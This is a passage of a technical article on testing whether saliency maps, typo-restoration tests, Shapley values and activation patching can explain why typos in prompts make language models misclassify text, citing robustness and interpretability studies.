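The gradient ranking beat random words in all six comparisons. The correlation may be near zero because it pools the three datasets. IMDb reviews are long, which makes altered words harder to rank highly, yet typos were easiest to detect in them. Such differences between datasets could cancel out a benefit within each one.

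Even a perfect detector of this kind would not answer the main question. It learns to separate altered texts that caused errors from unaltered texts, and Tuck and Verma excluded altered texts that the model still classified correctly. The detector could therefore succeed just by recognising that a text contains typos, whether or not they caused the error.

### New top words without new labels

Researchers at the software company Workday studied how often a small change to a text alters its top word (*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They left the instruction unchanged and edited the text by swapping neighbouring letters, deleting letters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, reordering nearby words, or translating the text into German and back. The letter edits affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters, which would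 be one to seven edits in the review "i had to look away - this was god awful".

The tests used signed deletion scores, with the probability of the model's chosen label as the target. They included 64,800 comparisons across six models and three datasets, including SST-2. The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four decoder-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among the decoder-only models, the rate was about 15% for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 8.3% for Llama 70B.

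The figures for BERT and RoBERTa may be unreliable. RoBERTa's label never changed, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words. BERT's label stayed the same 99.2% of the time, whereas Moradi and Samwald found that typos alone lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by more than 13 points. Zhang and colleagues do not mention training either model for these tasks. An untrained classifier might give nearly every text the same label, in which case the top word would mean very little.

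The results for the other models are more useful because they let us estimate all four cases. Qwen 7B kept its label for 96.1% of the altered texts, and the top word changed in 12.5% of those. The top word changed in 14.7% of all the altered texts, and the difference must come from the 3.9% with a new label. The table applies this calculation to each model and gives approximate numbers per 1,000 altered texts.

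| Model | New label, new top word | New label, same top word | Same label, new top word | Same label, same top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 27 | 12 | 120 | 841 |
| Llama 8B | 22 | 15 | 128 | 835 |
| Qwen 14B | 17 | 15 | 102 | 866 |
| Llama 70B | 9 | 6 | 74 | 911 |

When the label changed, the top word also changed in 54% to 69% of texts, compared with 8% to 13% when the label stayed the same. A label is therefore more likely to have changed if the top word did. But new labels were so rare that 82% to 89% of the texts with a new top word kept their old label, and so had no new error to explain.

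The method also partly creates the link between new labels and new top words, because the score measures support for whichever label the model chose. If "awful" supports "negative" and the model switches to "positive", "awful" now counts against the chosen label and will probably stop being the top word, even if the model processes it exactly as before.

These estimates cover all six kinds of change, not just typos, and a new label isn't always an error, since the original label may have been wrong. The formula, as Zhang and colleagues write it, also compares the positions of the top words, so deleting an earlier word could count as a change even when the top word stays the same. None of the figures show whether the new top word was one of the altered words.

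Zhang and colleagues report that this instability caused trouble at Workday, which used models like BERT to screen personnel and financial records. Auditors objected because correcting a typo could significantly change the reason given for a risk flag.

### Errors that leave the map almost unchanged

Conversely, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* that typos can make a classifier choose the wrong label while its saliency map stays similar to the original. A reader who trusted the map would have no reason to suspect an error.

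A map can fail to show an error in this way and still be accurate. Suppose three words contribute 3.0, 1.0 and −3.8 to the difference between the logits of "negative" and "positive". The total is 0.2, so the model answers "negative". If a typo lowers the second contribution from 1.0 to 0.7, the total becomes −0.1 and the model answers "positive". The two maps would look nearly identical, even though every score in both is correct. A reader could see the change in the printed numbers but would probably miss it when comparing colours.

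Maps can also fail to explain errors unrelated to typos. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that a map of the input made some language model failures clear, while others became clear only after a further analysis of connections inside the model. For a substantial fraction of the failures on MATH, a set of maths problems, neither the map nor the further analysis gave an explanation.

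### When a changed map is correct

Researchers have often treated false alarms as evidence against saliency methods. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients and LIME by searching for word substitutions that kept the label but changed the map as much as possible. Replacing fewer than 10% of the words lowered the rank correlation between the old and new maps by over 20%, and they called such explanations fragile.

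An example from Sinha and colleagues suggests that a map may change because the model's computation has changed. In three steps, the review "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model answered "negative" every time, but its confidence fell from 98% to 57%. Its computation had clearly changed, so a faithful map should have changed too. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the model or the explanation causes the fragility.

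*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a geometric reason for this, based on experiments with images. The boundary between two labels can bend sharply, so a tiny step near a bend can completely change the direction in which the model is most sensitive. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, a and b. If a is 3 and b is 2.9, a small change to a affects the output, but a small change to b does not. If b rises to 3.1, the reverse is true. The gradient map switches entirely from a to b although the output has risen by only 0.1, and both maps correctly show which input affects the output.

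*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the general argument that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged. Even a model choosing at random between two labels would repeat its answer half the time.

They tested the argument with a model that has two parts. The first part picks about 20% of the words in a review, and the second part chooses the label from those words alone, so the experimenters know which words it used without a saliency map. They then replaced words with similar ones, searching for replacements that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. After they replaced 10% of the words, 31.8% of SST-2 reviews had no overlap between the old and new selections, with synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%.

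An unchanged map would have been wrong for those reviews. But the percentages describe the worst replacements the search found, so they don't show how often an ordinary typo has this effect. The model is also unusual because it must select a few words, and it can select different ones when a review contains several clues.

The argument is even stronger for deletion scores like those in the Workday study. If a different word ranks first after a typo, and random variation isn't the reason, the model's response to deletions has changed, so the new top word is not an error in the map.

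To test a saliency method fairly, Ju and colleagues recommend using models that resist small changes to the input and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The model's reasoning is then more likely to have stayed the same, so any change in the map is more likely to come from the method. Leaving out low-confidence predictions is harder when the goal is to explain errors. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the classifiers' average confidence was 16 to 36 percentage points lower in their errors than in their original answers, so this filter could remove many of the cases that need explaining.

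## How can one test whether a particular typo caused the error?

The simplest way to test whether "Qetermine" caused an error is to change it back to "determine" and run the model again. If the model then answers correctly, the error depended on that typo, at least with the other six present. This restoration test requires neither a saliency map nor access to the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues compared only the clean instruction and the one with all seven typos.

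### Comparing the typo with the right word

To explain why the clean prompt and the prompt with the typo got different answers, the right comparison is between "Qetermine" and "determine", because the clean prompt had "determine" in that position. A deletion map instead compares "Qetermine" with a gap.

Deleting a typo and correcting it can give different estimates of its effect, and either estimate can be the larger one. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 when the prompt contains "determine", 0.30 when it contains "Qetermine" instead, and 0.30 when the word is deleted. A deletion map would give "Qetermine" a score of zero, even though the typo lowered the probability by 0.60. If the three probabilities were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.50, the typo would have lowered the probability by only 0.01, but its deletion score would be 0.39.

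Deletion is still useful as a second test once correcting the typo has restored the answer. In the first case, misspelling "determine" does exactly as much harm as deleting it, which suggests that the model lost the information in the word. If deleting "Qetermine" had instead raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.88, the garbled word itself would be lowering it. PromptRobust's explanation, that the typo draws focus away from "awful", would fit that result much better. Deletion has side effects, so this evidence is only suggestive.

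### Correcting typos singly and together

Correcting one typo at a time can mislead when either of two typos is enough to cause the error. If "Qetermine" and "Classhfy" are two such typos, correcting only one leaves the error in place, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither caused it. Adding each typo separately to the clean prompt identifies both, but this test misses typos that cause an error only in combination.

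With seven typos, an experimenter can test every combination. Each typo is either present or corrected, so there are 2⁷ = 128 versions of the instruction. Running each version once on all 872 SST-2 reviews produces 111,616 replies. Finding the typos took a similar amount of computation, about 100 passes through a dataset per instruction. From the replies, the experimenter can identify the smallest set of corrections that restores the right answer for each review.

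The search records can't replace this test because they cover only one order of edits. For example, the two-character attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) keeps the most damaging single edit and then looks for a second edit in the remaining words. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes attacks in general as a series of edits that each lower the probability of the correct label. The drop recorded for a later edit therefore includes any joint effect with the earlier ones.

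The following invented case has two typos, A and B.

| Typos in the prompt | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.8 |
| B only | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.2 |

Typo A lowers the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.5 if B is already there. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Typo B lowers the probability by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.6 if A is already there, so its value is 0.4. The two values add up to the total loss of 0.7. Shapley values over words are averaged over orders in the same way, but here every "absent" typo is a correctly spelled word, so the model never receives a sentence with gaps.

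Separately, the two typos would lower the probability by 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. The other 0.4 of the drop, more than half, comes from their interaction. As with "dull" and "awful", one colour per word can't show this. The interaction also affects how much correcting one typo helps. Correcting A raises the probability to 0.7 here, but would raise it only to 0.5 if the typos had the same Shapley values and no interaction.

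The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the total loss in the table is 3.58, and the interaction accounts for 1.42 of it, or 40% instead of 57%. The four probabilities are therefore worth printing next to any Shapley values.

Seven typos have 5,040 possible orders, but the 128 results are enough to average over all of them. They also show how each of the 21 pairs of typos interacts. The number of prompt versions doubles with each extra typo, so a prompt with 20 typos would have over a million. *DAAF* (2026), which describes a method for repairing AI agents, handles a similar problem by sampling some of the possible orders for applying its edits.

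### Unusable answers

A restoration test needs a rule for replies that contain no label. The simplest rule is to record three outcomes: right label, wrong label and no usable label. Accuracy is then u × c, where u is the share of replies that are usable and c is the share of usable replies that are right.

*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) separates programs that don't compile from programs that compile but give wrong results. The same calculation can divide a fall in accuracy between unusable replies and wrong labels. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's values before and after, which gives the Shapley value for two factors. Suppose typos reduce the share of replies that are usable, u, from 0.98 to 0.70, and the share of usable replies with the correct label, c, from 0.95 to 0.93. Accuracy, u × c, falls from 0.931 to 0.651,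 a loss of 0.280. Unusable replies account for 0.28 × 0.94 = 0.263 of that loss, and wrong labels for 0.02 × 0.84 = 0.017.

Careless scoring can reverse a result. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained a small add-on to help the model Phi-3.5 solve maths problems containing typos and other noise. With replies limited to 100 tokens, the add-on seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, but with a limit of 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The first test scored unfinished reasoning as an empty answer, which favoured anything that shortened replies.

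### Other typos as controls

If correcting "Qetermine" restores the correct answer, the experimenter can replace it with other misspellings, such as "determnie" or "detremine", to test whether that particular spelling matters. If the model answers correctly with these, the cause is something specific to "Qetermine", perhaps the tokens it is split into. If every misspelling causes the same error, the prompt probably just depends on that word.

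The experimenter should also put the same number of typos in other words. *Adv-BERT* (2020) does this by comparing typos in the words with the largest gradients, the words with the smallest, and random words. In the running example, "model" is the only long word left for this, apart from the labels. A typo there is a fair comparison for any one of the seven, but comparing larger sets requires a longer instruction.

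*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind. HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose damaging tokens, replaced up to 30% of the tokens in passages of text, and the control put random tokens in the same positions. GPT-2's average loss per token was 3.92 on clean text, 8.52 with the random tokens and 11.03 with HotFlip's. Random tokens therefore produced about two-thirds of the rise, and only the remaining third reflects HotFlip's choice of replacements.

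Other controls separate the effect of the wrong letters from the effects of the unusual token splits and extra tokens that come with them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares typos with the unchanged text split into different tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a prompt without misspelling any word. If neither control causes the error, the wrong letters are a more likely cause than the splits or the extra length.

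### Many samples

A typo that causes an error on one review may not cause one on another. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar dependence in Qwen3-32B by rewording multiple-choice questions, in ways meant to preserve the task, and listing the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. An experimenter who tried only one order could have blamed the rewording alone for an error that depended just as much on the order of the options.

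For a sentiment prompt, one should repeat the restoration test on many reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in both orders. If a search chose the typos for the harm they do on one set of reviews, some of the test reviews should come from outside that set, because part of the harm may be due to chance and not carry over. If the model's replies vary at random, one should also collect several replies to each version of the prompt.

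### Copying activations between runs

Restoration tests can show which typos caused an error, but not how they led to it inside the model. Researchers use activation patching to study this internal process. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the method as replacing some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with activations saved from a run on a different input.

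*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts and three runs. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere, or another position may hold a copy of it.

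To study a typo, the experimenter saves activations from the clean prompt and copies them, one at a time, into a run on the misspelled prompt. The usual measure is

recovery = (patched − misspelled) / (clean − misspelled)

where each term is the value of the target in that run. If the target is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the misspelled run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 3/4, or 75%. When the error is a reply of "None", a suitable target is the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "None". The choice needs care, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different targets and different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions.

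Patching also requires matching positions in the two prompts, and typos often shift positions by adding tokens. For this reason, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, restricted patching in pretrained models to replaced words and words with shuffled letters. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead aligns prompts of different lengths by marking corresponding points in both, such as section headings, and matching the positions between those points proportionally. For typos, word boundaries could mark these points. Patching only a word's last token is simpler, since models tend to form a representation of the whole word there.

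### What patching has found

In most language models, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so a typo in the instruction can affect how the model processes every later word. Garg and Beck measured this in a small model trained on number sequences. In its first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from the last position, where the model produces its answer. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

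The activation at "awful" can therefore carry the effect of "Qetermine" even though "awful" is spelled correctly. If copying the clean activation at "awful" into the misspelled run restored "negative", the typos would have acted at least partly through that position. This experiment would test PromptRobust's claim more directly than any comparison of colours. Restoring the answer still wouldn't prove that the typos distracted the model, because the clean activation may also restore task information that the typos had removed.

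Labiosa and colleagues patched whole layers on maths problems that the models solved in their original form but got wrong once typos or other noise were added. They ran two controls. The first restored every layer, which should fix nearly all the errors. It fixed 100% for Phi-3.5 and 90% for Llama-3-8B, but only 60% for Gemma-2-9B. The second copied in random numbers, which should fix almost none, but it fixed 20.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. They treated a model's results as confirmed only if restoring every layer fixed at least 80% of its errors.

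For Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring early layers helped most, although noise changed the activations most in other layers. Across layers, the size of the change correlated negatively with the benefit of restoring it (−0.72 to −0.88). Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that these correlations rest on only about three to five independent data points, so their exact size is unreliable. They are still a good reason not to assume that the largest change in activations or in colours marks the cause of an error.

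Even a successful patch may explain only part of an error. Hu and colleagues adjusted one attention output at the last position, in the direction that separated the clean run from the reworded one. This fixed only 16 of 37 errors. Adjustments taken from other questions with the same answer letter fixed 10 of 148, and random ones fixed none of 148, so the direction mattered. In a related experiment, they found that the effect of a patch differed substantially from that of rewording the whole question.

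### How a model recovers a misspelled word

A model can often recover the intended word from a misspelling. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer where this happens. They randomly split single-token words into two to five pieces. At each layer of Llama2-7B, they compared the activations at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if the closest match was the original word.

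The model recovered the most split words, more than 80%, around layer 15 of 32. For words with a swapped, deleted or inserted letter, the peak was about 40%. The model recovered 93% of the split words and 66% of the misspelled ones in at least one layer. This agrees with the GSM8K tests, in which wrong letters also did more harm than unusual splits. But a word can fail this strict test and still convey enough meaning for the task, so the other 60% of typos wouldn't necessarily cause errors.

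Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find out how Llama2-7B joins two pieces of a word. For example, the model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor" but largely fails to assemble "err" and "or" into "error". Copying a single attention output in the second layer from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. When the pairs shared a first piece but had different second pieces, that copy closed only 1%, while copying the output of that layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

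This took one to five layers in most of the twelve models studied, and five to ten in those with an older way of encoding position. The experiments covered only correctly spelled words that also exist as single tokens. For a typo such as "Qetermine", the results suggest patching the last fragment in the early layers, before the rest of the model uses the result. If the activations there come to resemble those for "determine" and the model still makes the error, a failure to recognise the word probably didn't cause it.

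*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looks for the parts of a model that respond to typos. The model reads a definition such as "a young swan" and has to answer "cygnet". Each neuron's score is its average activation on misspelled definitions minus the higher of its average activations on clean definitions and on artificially split ones. The study then switches off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores.

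| Accuracy | Clean definitions | Definitions with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Without random neurons | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Without typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Without random neurons | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Without typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These neurons matter more than random ones, but they aren't specific to typos, since switching them off in the smaller model lowered accuracy by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. The study also states that its method can't separate neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt, so high activity at "Qetermine" could reflect either repair or disruption.

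The same study examined attention heads, the separate units that calculate attention weights. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention more widely across tokens, which is some evidence against the idea that typos generally capture a model's attention. However, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a blog post by emilyzfliu about GPT-2, found that replacing random characters more often made attention more concentrated. The two studies used different models and amounts of noise, so neither is strong evidence about what happens with a sentiment prompt.

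### How typos spread through GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Chan and colleagues studied keyboard typos alongside five other kinds of noise: random characters, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They sampled 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. For each kind of noise, they measured the loss, how much the activations changed, and how much the generated text changed, calculated as the edit distance between the outputs divided by the length of the longer one. The table gives some results for the smallest GPT-2.

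| Noise | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% | Change in generated text at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 | 0.51 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 | 0.18 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 | 0.11 |

The typo rate is a percentage of characters, while the random-token rate is a percentage of tokens, so the two are not directly comparable. Typos look the most harmful at 5%, but at that rate a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one typo. The loss for typos also falls as their rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the text gets harder to read. One likely reason is that typos change which tokens the model has to predict, so the losses at different rates are averages over different tokens.

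The same mismatch affects the activations. Typos and random characters made the activations least similar to those from the clean prompts, but Chan and colleagues say that these differences can't be attributed to changes at matching positions.

They also patched each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, copying its clean output into the noisy run. Patching recovered the most loss for copying heads, which tend to promote the tokens they attend to. After accounting for each head's layer and strength, the correlation between its copying score and the loss recovered was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. They did not patch typos, because typos change the number of tokens. The study shows that typos disturb a model's activations and output, but its strongest causal evidence comes from other kinds of noise. It also measures how well models continue a passage, not whether they can still classify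 a review.

### Cost and access

Most of the tests below cost more than a simple saliency map, but each can establish something that the map can't.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one typo | Whether the error depends on that typo while the others remain | One run per typo | Misses typos that duplicate each other |
| Testing all combinations | Which typos act together, and by how much | 128 runs for seven typos | The number of runs doubles with each typo |
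| Activation patching | Whether restoring one internal state restores the answer | 960 patched runs for 32 layers and 30 positions | Needs weights and matching positions |
| Checking word recovery | Whether the model represents the typo like the correct word | One run, plus a comparison with the vocabulary at each layer | A match doesn't show that the answer depends on it |
| Switching off neurons | Whether the answer depends on those neurons | Runs to choose the neurons, then one per test prompt | Can't separate repair from damage |

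Only the first two methods work on a model available solely through an API. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), for example, queried GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash through their APIs and ran open-weight models locally. Patching an open model in place of a commercial one is risky because harmful typos transfer poorly between models.

Restoration tests also require more queries when an API returns only text. Estimating the share of "negative" replies to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 replies per version, or 12,800 for all 128 versions of one prompt. To reduce that number, an experimenter can first correct each typo singly and add each one singly to the clean prompt, then run the full set only if those 14 versions leave the cause unclear.
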